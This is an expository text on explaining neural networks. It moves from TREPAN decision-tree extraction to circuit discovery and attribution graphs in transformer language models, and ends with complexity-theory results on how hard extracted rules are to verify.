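Artificial inputs keep TREPAN from running short of examples as the tree grows, as ordinary tree learners do. One of Craven's data sets had 468 DNA sequences. If every test divided them evenly, only about 29 would reach each leaf after four tests, too few to choose the next test reliably. TREPAN can add artificial inputs at every leaf, and Craven and Shavlik used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test.

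Realistic inputs are harder to generate than random ones. TREPAN counts how often each value of a categorical feature occurs. For a numerical feature, it places a small bell curve around each training value and averages the curves. It then draws a value for each feature separately, which can produce impossible cases. If half the patients in a data set are men and a tenth are pregnant, some artificial patients will be pregnant men.

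To reduce this problem, TREPAN can re-estimate the frequencies at a new leaf, using only the training examples that reach it. After a test on sex, for example, the model for men would no longer include pregnancy. But a local model is based on fewer examples, so TREPAN adopts one only if a statistical test shows that its estimates differ significantly from those of the model used higher in the tree. Some unrealistic combinations can still occur. On a telephone-fault problem with many dependent features, Craven obtained more faithful trees without any artificial inputs.

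The priority of a leaf N in step 5 is

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)),

where reach(N) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at N, and fidelity(N) is the share of those for which the leaf gives the network's answer. The product estimates how much of the tree's total disagreement with the network occurs at that leaf. A leaf that is wrong half the time but receives 2 per cent of inputs scores 0.01, while one that is wrong a tenth of the time and receives 40 per cent scores 0.04 and comes first.

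TREPAN compares tests by information gain. If pⱼ is the share of cases in class j, the uncertainty about the class in a set of cases S is

info(S) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ.

This is 0 if all cases belong to one class, and 1 if two classes are equally common. The gain of a test is info(S) minus the average uncertainty left in the groups it creates, weighted by group size.

The search begins with the best test on a single feature. It then repeatedly adds a condition, either leaving m unchanged or raising it by one, so "2 of {a, b}" can become "2 of {a, b, c}" or "3 of {a, b, c}". Each change must also significantly alter how the test divides the cases, which guards against fitting chance patterns in the sample. TREPAN keeps the best two tests at each stage (a beam search of width two). Craven and Shavlik first described a simpler search that kept only one test and used a related measure called the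 gain ratio.

The method stops splitting a leaf when all its cases have the same class and there are at least z²(1 − ε)/ε of them, where ε is the largest share of exceptions the user will tolerate and z depends on the desired confidence level. For 95 per cent confidence that exceptions make up no more than 5 per cent, z is 1.645 and the leaf needs 52 cases.

The user also sets the maximum number of tests, which was 15 in Craven and Shavlik's experiments. Each expansion adds to the previous tree, so TREPAN produces a series of increasingly detailed trees and can return the one that agrees best with the network on a separate set of examples. It then prunes the tree by merging branches that all lead to the same class, which leaves the tree's answers unchanged. Users thus get the control over length and fidelity that Craven had found missing from earlier methods.

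TREPAN's tree also gives an answer for every input from the start, though any particular answer may differ from the network's. Thrun's rules match the network exactly where they apply, but they leave some inputs uncovered, and those inputs become harder to locate as the rules accumulate.

### One expansion, traced

The five-input network can serve as the oracle. It turns y on when 6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 − 4·x5 is greater than 9, but TREPAN can use only its answers. Suppose there are 24 training examples, each input is true half the time, and the user wants 1,024 cases at each leaf. TREPAN adds 1,000 artificial inputs at the root. To keep the numbers exact, suppose each of the 32 possible inputs occurs 32 times in the combined sample. The network turns y on for 256 of these cases, so the initial uncertainty is 0.811.

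| Test | Cases that pass | "On" among these | "On" among the rest | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 512 | 256 | 0 | 0.311 |
| at least 2 of {x1, x2} | 256 | 192 | 64 | 0.298 |
| at least 2 of {x1, x2, x3} | 512 | 256 | 0 | 0.311 |
| at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3, not x5} | 320 | 256 | 0 | 0.586 |

The best single-feature test is x1. Adding any one condition to it lowers the gain, so a search that kept only the best test would stop there. TREPAN keeps two tests, so it also retains "at least 2 of {x1, x2}". Adding x3 to that test brings the gain back to 0.311, and then adding "not x5" and raising m to 3 gives 0.586. No further change increases the gain, so TREPAN uses this test at the root.

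The 704 cases that fail the test are all "off", so TREPAN closes that leaf and labels the other one "on". To expand the "on" leaf, TREPAN needs more inputs that pass the test. It picks conditions at random, favouring the more probable ones, and makes them true until three hold. It then draws the remaining features from its model, so the fourth condition also holds in half of the artificial inputs.

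Craven states that this procedure reproduces the correct distribution of inputs that pass the test, but here it does not. Only a fifth of the inputs that really pass meet all four conditions. As a result, about an eighth of the new cases are "off" instead of a fifth. The leaf's priority is then 0.3125 × 0.125, or about 0.04, instead of the true value of 0.0625. In a larger tree, such errors could change the order in which TREPAN expands the leaves.

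The error does no harm here because no other leaf is open. The test x1 separates the remaining cases perfectly. In the finished tree, y is on if at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3, not x5} hold and x1 is true. This matches the network on all 32 inputs.

### What an expansion costs

Craven proved that the time to expand one leaf grows no faster than

O(m²n³v²),

where m is now the number of cases at the leaf, n is the number of features, and v is the largest number of values that a categorical feature can have (2 if all features are numerical). Three factors produce the bound. Checking one test against all the cases takes up to m·n·v steps, because a test can have as many as n·v conditions. Each round of the search considers up to m·n changes, because a numerical feature can have a different threshold for nearly every case. The search can last up to n·v rounds. Generating the artificial inputs takes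 less time than this.

Doubling the number of features can therefore multiply the time by eight, and doubling the sample can multiply it by four. The numbers of hidden units and weights affect only the time each query takes, which Craven treats as constant. In an ordinary layered network, a query takes roughly one multiplication per weight, so 1,000 queries to a network with a million weights take about a billion multiplications.

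This is a strong result about how much work extraction takes, but it covers only one leaf. Craven treats the size of the tree as a constant because the user sets the limit. The bound doesn't show how large a tree must be to reach a given fidelity. A full tree with four levels has 15 tests, and one with twenty levels has more than a million.

Even a very simple network can require a large tree. Suppose a network has two numerical inputs and turns on whenever x1 is greater than x2. It needs only two weights, 1 and −1. TREPAN's tests compare each feature with fixed thresholds, so a tree can only approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. If the inputs are spread evenly, halving the remaining disagreement between tree and network takes about twice as many steps, and no finite tree matches the network exactly. Craven recognised that complete trees might be unreadable or impossible for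 such networks. He turned to learnability theory, the mathematical study of what learning programs can achieve with limited data and time, to relate fidelity to computation, but left the question open.

### What the answers cannot show

Even a tree that matches a network's outputs perfectly does not show how the network computes them. In the two-input network used to compare the interval methods, y is on exactly when x1 is true, so TREPAN could describe it with the single test "x1". This test fully describes the network's behaviour but omits x2, which strongly affects both hidden units before its effects cancel at the output. TREPAN could extract the same tree from a network with one weight and no hidden units.

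The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the network. If an engineer removed h2, y would be on only when x1 and x2 were both true, and no one could have predicted this from the tree.

The order of the tests can also mislead readers, because the network adds up all the weighted inputs at once. The traced tree counts four conditions and then checks x1, while the equivalent rule given earlier checks x1 and then counts three conditions.

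A sample of answers can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a network behaves unusually only when ten particular inputs, each true half the time, are all true. A random sample of 1,000 cases has a 38 per cent chance of including none in which this happens. If the behaviour depends on twenty inputs, the chance is 99.9 per cent. Thrun's method could not miss the exception this way, because it would not confirm any rule that the exception contradicts.

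Craven distinguished between what a network has learned and how the network represents it. For those interested in the representation, he suggested using TREPAN to predict the activity of a hidden unit or a group of units. In the two-input network, this would show that h1 is on when x1 and x2 are both true, but not how h1 affects the output unit. Finding that out would require examining the weights that leave h1, or changing its activation and observing the effect on y.

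## How circuit discovery and attribution graphs work

Changing a hidden unit's activation and observing the output is also the basic experiment of circuit discovery. Researchers mostly perform it on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. This list, called the residual stream, passes through a series of layers, each of which adds its results to the list. A layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. The MLP block is a small network whose hidden units, or neurons, work much like those of the 1990s. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the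 more likely it is to come next.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried to reverse-engineer transformers, starting with models that had at most two layers and no MLP blocks. GPT-3, a language model of the time, was much larger, with 96 layers.

### Replacing the activity of one part

Circuit discovery starts with a behaviour and a number that measures it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) study subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", so they measure the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". They pair this input with "The parent", which needs "is" instead.

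Activation patching uses such a pair to test one part of the model, such as a neuron or a whole block. The researcher runs the model on both inputs and records the part's activity each time, then runs the model on the first input again, replacing the part's activity with that recorded on the second. If the measure changes a lot, the part matters for the behaviour.

In the two-input network from the previous section, hidden unit h1 is on when x1 and x2 are both true, h2 is on when only x1 is true, and the total for y is 10·h1 + 10·h2 − 5. Suppose the network is run twice, first with x1 and x2 both true and then with both false.

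| Run | h1 | h2 | Total for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.00 |
| Both false | 0.000 | 0.007 | −4.93 |
| Both true, h1 from the other run | 0.000 | 0.007 | −4.93 |
| Both true, h2 from the other run | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.00 |

Only h1 matters for this pair, so the circuit runs from the inputs through h1 to y. But if x2 is false in the first input, the same test shows that h2 matters instead, so the circuit depends on the chosen inputs as well as the network.

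"The parents" and "The parent" differ only in number, so patching between them cannot reveal a part that responds the same way to both, even if the model needs that part to produce a verb at all. Some researchers instead replace a part's activity with its average over many inputs, or with zero, but zero may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

### Searching for the whole circuit

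Patching every part by hand takes a long time. Conmy and colleagues automated the work with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which they presented in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). A later survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), describes its loop:

1. Draw the model as a graph in which nodes are parts of the model and each edge carries the output of one part to another.
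2. Start at the output and work backwards.
3. At each edge, replace the activity it carries with the activity from a contrasting input.
4. Measure the change in the model's output, either with a difference in logits or with the KL divergence, which compares all the output probabilities.
5. If the change is below a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

The edges that remain are the circuit. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC recovered most of a language-model circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. The threshold plays a similar role to the size limit in TREPAN. Raising the threshold gives a smaller circuit but usually lowers its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour.

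The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect the circuit it finds. Suppose either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour. Replacing the first has no effect, so ACDC removes it. The second is now essential, so it stays. The circuit shows only one of the model's two routes, and testing the edges in the reverse order would have kept the other.

ACDC runs the model once for every edge it tests, so a graph with 30,000 edges needs 30,000 runs for each pair of inputs. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects together. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how each weight affects the error, gives the slope of the measure m with respect to the activity v of every part. If x is the original input and x′ is the paired one, the estimated effect of a part is

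(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v.

In the two-input network, if m is the total for y, the estimate for h1 is 0.993 × 10 = 9.93, which is exact because the total is linear in h1. If m is the activation of y, the estimate is far too low. The output is almost fully on, where the slope of the logistic function is only 0.00665, so the estimate is 0.993 × 10 × 0.00665, or about 0.066, while patching h1 lowers y by 0.986.

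Integrated gradients, a more careful version, averages the slope over several points between the two activities. With ten points, the estimate for h1 is 0.985. This takes ten backward passes, still far fewer than one run per edge. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP in almost all of their comparisons. RelP needs only one backward pass and replaces the model's non-linear functions with linear approximations suited to the particular input.

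### From neurons to learned features

These searches identify the parts that matter but don't show what each part represents. Attention heads (the components of an attention block) and whole MLP blocks have many unrelated roles. Neurons are smaller, but many also seemed to combine unrelated roles, so researchers call them polysemantic. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

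The usual explanation was superposition, in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has more concepts to represent than neurons. The same kind of distributed representation made unit-by-unit rules hard to interpret in the 1990s.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers to represent three concepts. It can assign them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Neither number stands for a single concept, but the concepts can still be recovered. If only the second concept is present, the activity is (−0.5, 0.87). Its dot products with the three directions (multiplying matching numbers and adding the results) are about −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Setting the negative results to zero leaves only the second concept, at full strength. If the first and second concepts are present together, the same calculation recovers each at half strength, 0.5. The method therefore works best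 when few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from examples of a model's activity. It converts the activity x at one place in the model into a longer list

f = g(W·(x − b₁) + b₂),

where W, b₁ and b₂ are learned, and g typically sets negative values to zero. Each entry in f is a feature, which here means a learned direction of internal activity, whereas in the 1990s it meant an input variable. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions of the active features. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activity and also penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

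Sparse autoencoders describe the activity at one point, but a circuit also needs the connections between points. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain why those connections are hard to trace through an MLP block. A feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so a circuit that includes them all becomes too large to handle. They instead used transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input using sparse features in place of the neurons. Researchers can then calculate the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another from the weights, without tracing it through the original neurons.

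### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues combined these ideas in *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025. Their method produces an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

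Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ).

The first sum runs over the layers and compares the transcoder's output ŷ with the real MLP output y. The second sum runs over the features. Here aᵢ is a feature's activation, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the size of its outgoing weights, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the second sum roughly counts the active features. Lu, Setiono and Liu's penalty for pruning networks used the same principle to count weights.

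Connecting each feature to many layers shortens the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. But it hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, so the shorter graph misrepresents the original model if the model contains that loop.

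Training a transcoder takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a processor for AI work, for a transcoder with 2 million features on a model with 2 billion parameters. They estimate about 3,844 hours to train one with 5 million features on three times as much text, for a model with 9 billion parameters. Researchers can then use the trained transcoder to produce graphs for any number of prompts.

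Replacing the MLP outputs with the transcoder's outputs gives a replacement model. Its errors can grow from layer to layer, and the largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder missed at each point. They also freeze the attention patterns at their values in the original model, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. The attention patterns determine how much information each position takes from the others. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match however poor the transcoder is, so it is not evidence of a good explanation.

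The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely outputs. The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w is the combined weight of all direct routes from s to t, including those through the frozen attention patterns. Suppose s adds (2, 1) to the residual stream for each unit of activation, and t multiplies the two numbers by 0.5 and 1. If the only route is the residual stream itself, w is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. If s has an activation of 3, the edge has a weight of 6. The weights of all edges into a feature add up to its total input, much as weighted inputs do in a 1990s unit.

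Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the method next estimates each node's influence on the output through all possible paths. It ignores the signs of the edges and divides each weight by the sum of all weights entering the same node. If A is now the matrix of these shares, the matrix of total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two edges, A³ paths of three, and so on. For example, if a feature supplies three-quarters of the output's input, and a token supplies half of that feature's input, the token's influence along this path is 3/8. The method keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the total influence, then removes weak edges between them. Because it ignores signs, two opposing effects both count as influence, even if they cancel.

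A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group related features into supernodes by hand. In a prompt that asked for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to different forms of the word "Digital". Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, and all three features influenced the same later features, so the researchers grouped them into one supernode. They tried to automate the grouping, but none of the methods they tried produced all the groups they needed.

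The last step is to change a group of features in the original model and compare the effects with those the graph predicts. This test is limited because the researchers hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects on features up to that layer will match the graph's direct links. Only effects in later layers can contradict the graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic language model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or identified the state first and then its capital.

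In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Separately, features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group then activate features that promote "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

To check the graph, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time by setting the features to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the group that promotes capitals but barely affected "Texas". When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, the model's answers were no longer capitals.

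They then ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a similar graph that led through "California" to "Sacramento". On the original "Dallas" prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This swap is the best evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because the researchers had chosen the groups and their labels before the tests, and the way they intervened did not guarantee that the final answer would change. One reason for caution is that Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

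### What a graph leaves out

Freezing the attention patterns leaves an important part of the computation out of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused the model to answer "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model took information from that position because "Sally" followed "Aunt" there. In a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly omitted how the model recognised the correct option.

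Graphs also omit, by default, features that are inactive on the input being traced. When both inputs to the two-input network are true, the graph would leave out h2 and run from x1 and x2 through h1 to y. A reader might conclude that the output depends on x2, but y stays on when x2 becomes false because h2 activates in place of h1. TREPAN's single test, "x1", would have predicted this correctly.

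### Changes to the method in 2026

Several groups went back to building circuits from neurons in 2026. Arora and colleagues measured the activations of individual neurons, whereas earlier comparisons had used the MLP block's combined output. The circuits they found with RelP were as small and faithful as those from sparse autoencoders. They also repeated the Dallas study on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found small groups of neurons for steps such as linking a city to its state. A circuit of neurons needs no replacement model, so it has no error nodes.

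Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in another language model had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to two contexts that look unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the name "John" in both. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

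These results weaken the case against neurons, but they don't show that concepts are local. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so a person would still have to read many neurons to follow how the model recalls that fact. Cammarata goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons in the image model that had made superposition seem convincing.

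Other researchers automated the grouping and labelling of features. *ADAG* (2026) applies such a method to the Dallas question on Llama 3.1 8B. Changing a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the most likely answer, with a probability of 93.4 per cent. The graph also contained many groups related to other states and their capitals, but changing these hardly affected the answer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to a model that handles images and text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

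*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap left by frozen attention with a tool that can show which features affect where an attention head attends. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) instead narrows the task to graphing only how a model's computation differs from its base model's.

### How circuits differ from extracted rules

Like a decompositional method, circuit discovery describes a network's internal parts. In the 1990s these parts were usually the network's own hidden units, but in an attribution graph they are usually the features of a second network that imitates the first. A transcoder learns from each MLP block's inputs and outputs without using the block's weights, so training one resembles applying a pedagogical method one block at a time. The nearest precedent is Setiono's hidden-unit splitting, which trained small subnetworks to reproduce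 a hidden unit's behaviour.

This avoids Craven's objection to special training, because the original model remains unchanged. But a transcoder can reproduce a block's outputs by a different mechanism than the block uses. Circuits that use the model's own neurons or attention heads don't have this problem.

The links in a circuit also differ from rules. The rule "Promoter, if Minus10 and Minus35" states exactly when the conclusion follows. An edge with a weight of 6 gives the size of one contribution on one prompt, and the reader needs the other contributions and the feature's threshold to know whether it was enough to activate the feature. Such an edge is closer to the weighted counts that MofN sometimes left in place. So comparing the number of edges in a graph with the number of conditions in a rule set doesn't show which is easier to understand.

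Extracted rules differ most from circuits and attribution graphs in scope. A valid rule covers every input that meets its conditions. An ACDC circuit covers the inputs a researcher chose to represent a task, and an attribution graph covers a single prompt. Thrun's method starts with a rule for one example and widens it while the proof still holds. Attribution graphs have no equivalent step, so researchers have to repeat the analysis on other prompts to see whether the same mechanism appears.

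The weights a transcoder provides between features are the same for every prompt, so they could in principle support a general description. In practice, many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that features must share the limited space of the residual stream, which creates connections that are useless or even harmful to the model. They studied this in a transformer with only one layer.

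Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they limited the analysis to features active on two-digit addition. Most of the connections then made sense. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both promoted numbers ending in 5. Addition is unusually easy to study because the researchers could run all 10,000 problems and see when each feature was active. Even so, they had made many mistakes earlier, when they tried to label these features from ordinary text.

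## What proofs say about the cost and size of explanations

Trying every input works for two-digit addition, but rarely for a whole network. A network with 100 true-or-false inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input combinations, so a claim about all of them needs a proof. How hard such a network is to explain depends on the number of candidate rules, the length of the shortest correct description, and the difficulty of checking a rule. A network can be easy in one of these respects and very hard in another, though discussions of scale often treat them as one problem.

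### How many candidate rules there are

Each true-or-false input triples the number of possible conjunctive rules, which gives 3ⁿ rules for n inputs. In a single unit, the signs of the weights settle the direction of each condition, so each input only doubles the number and the total is 2ⁿ. If rules can have at most k conditions, the number falls to

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i)

when the directions are known, because each choice of inputs then gives only one rule.

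| Candidate rules | 20 inputs | 40 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, directions unknown | 3.5 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Any length, directions known | 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| At most three conditions, directions unknown | 9,921 | 82,241 |
| At most three conditions, directions known | 1,351 | 10,701 |

Doubling the number of inputs squares the totals in the first two rows but multiplies those in the last two by only about eight. A length limit therefore keeps the search manageable if short valid rules exist.

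A search that also uses the sizes of the weights has fewer rules to examine. Craven cites a result by Sethi and Yoo that leaves roughly 2ⁿ√(2/πn) rules to search for n inputs. For 20 inputs, that is about 187,000 rules instead of 1,048,576, but the number still almost doubles with each new input.

The number of candidate rules matters only to methods that search through them. TREPAN never lists them, and its time to expand a leaf grows only polynomially with the number of features. A huge number of candidates therefore doesn't prove that a good description is hard to find.

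### How long the shortest description is

A faster program cannot help if even the shortest description is long. For example, if a unit is on when at least 5 of its 10 inputs are true, the shortest complete list of conjunctive rules for it has 252 rules. When exactly five inputs are true, a valid rule that covers the case must require all five. If it left one out, it would also apply when only the other four were true, and the unit would then be off. Each of the C(10, 5) = 252 sets of five inputs therefore needs its own rule, and these 252 rules are enough.

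The same argument shows that "at least m of n" always needs C(n, m) conjunctive rules. "At least 10 of 20" needs 184,756 conjunctive rules but only one m-of-n rule, and a single unit with 20 equal weights can compute it. Alexander and Mozer's rule for promoters, "at least 5 of 13", shows a similar saving in practice, since it would take 1,287 conjunctive rules.

Decision trees that test one input at a time have the same problem, because each path to an "on" leaf is a conjunctive rule. A tree for "at least 10 of 20" therefore needs at least 184,756 "on" leaves. A binary decision diagram, which is like a tree whose branches can rejoin, needs only 110 test nodes, because branches can rejoin when they have the same number of true inputs and the same number of false ones.

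Parity functions, which are on when an odd number of inputs are true, are worse for trees because changing any one input always changes the answer. A valid rule must therefore specify every input. With 20 inputs, a list of conjunctive rules for "on" needs 524,288 entries, and a tree with single-input tests needs 1,048,575 tests. A smaller tree is not a useful approximation, because if all input combinations are equally common, any leaf reached after fewer than 20 tests is right only half the time.

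A small network with 20 hidden units and 420 connections can compute the same function. Every input connects to every hidden unit with a weight of 1. The first hidden unit is on if at least one input is true, the second if at least two are, and so on. The hidden units' weights to the output alternate between 1 and −1, and the output's threshold term is −0.5. If seven inputs are true, the first seven hidden units are on and their contributions add up to 1, so the output's total is 0.5 and the output is on. An eighth true input brings the total down to −0.5 and turns the output off.

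Parity has short descriptions in other languages. A tree needs only 20 tests if each can have the form "at least k of the 20 inputs", and a decision diagram needs 39 single-input tests. But TREPAN would probably not find the short tree. Any test on fewer than 20 inputs has an information gain of zero, so nothing would guide its search towards the tests on all 20.

Training may not find the small network that computes parity, which *QuasiNet* (2024) describes as a classic and rather hard problem for neural networks. Parity proves that an ordinary tree sometimes has to be much larger than a network that computes the same function, but it is weak evidence that this is common for networks trained on real data.

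If a network's output is a number instead of a class, no finite set of rules may be able to describe it exactly. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves this for networks of ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Unless such a network's output is constant, no finite, consistent set of ordinary if-then rules, m-of-n rules or rules about weighted sums can determine it exactly. For example, "if x is between 1 and 2, the output is between 1 and 2" fits a network that returns x, but it also fits many other functions. A classifier is easier to describe because the rules only have to give the right class.

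### How hard it is to check a rule

One counterexample is enough to show that a rule is false, but showing that it is true requires ruling out every counterexample, and there may be no short way to do so. Computer scientists put such problems in the class co-NP, where every "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. NP is the class where every "yes" answer has such a proof. The hardest problems in each class are called complete, and no program can solve all cases of a complete problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

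Golea (1996), in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, showed that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and that the same is true of extracting rules directly from data. Researchers therefore wouldn't necessarily avoid the difficulty by learning rules from the data instead.

Wurm proved that checking an extracted rule is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. The result covers conjunctive rules, m-of-n rules, rules about weighted sums, and rules that say an output never falls as certain inputs rise. His proof turns a logic problem called 3SAT into a question about a rule. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as

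(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c),

and the question is whether any choice of true and false makes every clause true. Wurm builds a network from the formula in four steps:

1. Give the network one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable.
2. For each variable, add a "true" unit with activation 2x − 1 and a "false" unit with activation 1 − 2x, both limited to the range from 0 to 1.
3. For each clause, add up the three units that match its terms, and limit the result to 1.
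4. Add up the q clauses, subtract q − 1, and replace a negative result with 0. This is the output.

The rule to check is "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". If a and b are 1 and c is 0, both clauses in the example equal 1. The output is then 2 − 1 = 1, so the rule is false.

Now suppose that no choice of true and false satisfies the formula. If each value of any input is rounded to 0 or 1, at least one clause contains only false terms. The units for those terms are at 0 for the original input too, so that clause adds nothing and the output is 0. The rule is therefore true exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied, so a fast method for checking every rule would also solve every 3SAT problem quickly.

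The construction also shows that a short description can be hard to check. If the formula cannot be satisfied, the network outputs 0 on every permitted input. That description fits in one line, but confirming it may be very hard. With parity, the list has more than half a million rules, but each rule specifies the value of every input, so a single run of the network is enough to check that rule.

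Even very simple networks can be hard to check. Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that deciding whether any permitted input produces a specified output is NP-complete, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The problem remains NP-complete even if all weights and biases are limited to one negative value, one positive value and zero.

They also showed that the difficulty comes from not knowing which ReLU units are active. Once that is known, the rest of the network is linear, and linear programming can settle the question quickly. With ten ReLU units there are at most 1,024 combinations to check, but with 1,000 there are up to about 10³⁰¹. The problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. Thrun's method avoided this growth, but as a result it sometimes failed to confirm a valid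 rule.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares several questions about networks with the same questions about simpler models. Both kinds of model have only true-or-false inputs and outputs.

| Question | Decision tree or diagram | Single unit | Network with hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these input values guarantee the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | co-NP-complete |
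| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do any k of this case's input values guarantee its answer? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs that meet these conditions get a "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Most researchers believe the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP, because solving its problems means deciding whether something exists that works in every case. #P is the class of counting problems related to NP.

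The table supports the case for extracting a tree, since three of the four questions are easy to answer for trees. But finding the shortest explanation of a particular answer is hard even with a tree.

The last row concerns exact counts, and fidelity is still easy to estimate by sampling. About 9,600 random inputs are enough to estimate how often a rule set agrees with a network to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the network's size. Measuring typical agreement this way takes little computation, but it cannot rule out rare exceptions.

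Most of Barceló and colleagues' hardness results hold for networks with only a few layers, so these results cannot explain why deeper networks might be harder to interpret. To study depth, they used a finer-grained complexity theory and limited the precision of the weights. They showed that, under a standard but unproved assumption, deciding whether changing k inputs can change a network's answer is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six.

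### What learning theory guarantees for extracted trees

Craven looked to learnability theory for guarantees about TREPAN's trees. A class of functions is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if, for any function in the class and any distribution of inputs, a program can find a description with an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Learning is efficient if the time it takes grows only polynomially with the number of features, the size of the function, 1/ε and 1/δ. When the function is a network, an error of ε means a fidelity of 1 − ε.

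The main obstacle is finding a small tree that closely matches the network, if one exists, rather than a lack of data. Suppose there are 20 true-or-false inputs, and a tree with 15 single-input tests agrees with the network on every one of about 1,500 randomly drawn cases. A standard counting argument then guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that the tree's fidelity is at least 95 per cent.

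When Craven wrote, nobody knew an efficient method for learning decision trees in general. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler had a method for trees of low rank, but its running time grows exponentially with the rank. A simple chain of tests has rank 1, and a complete tree with d levels has rank d. A tree for parity on 20 inputs has rank 20, and a user cannot know in advance the rank of the tree needed to represent a network.

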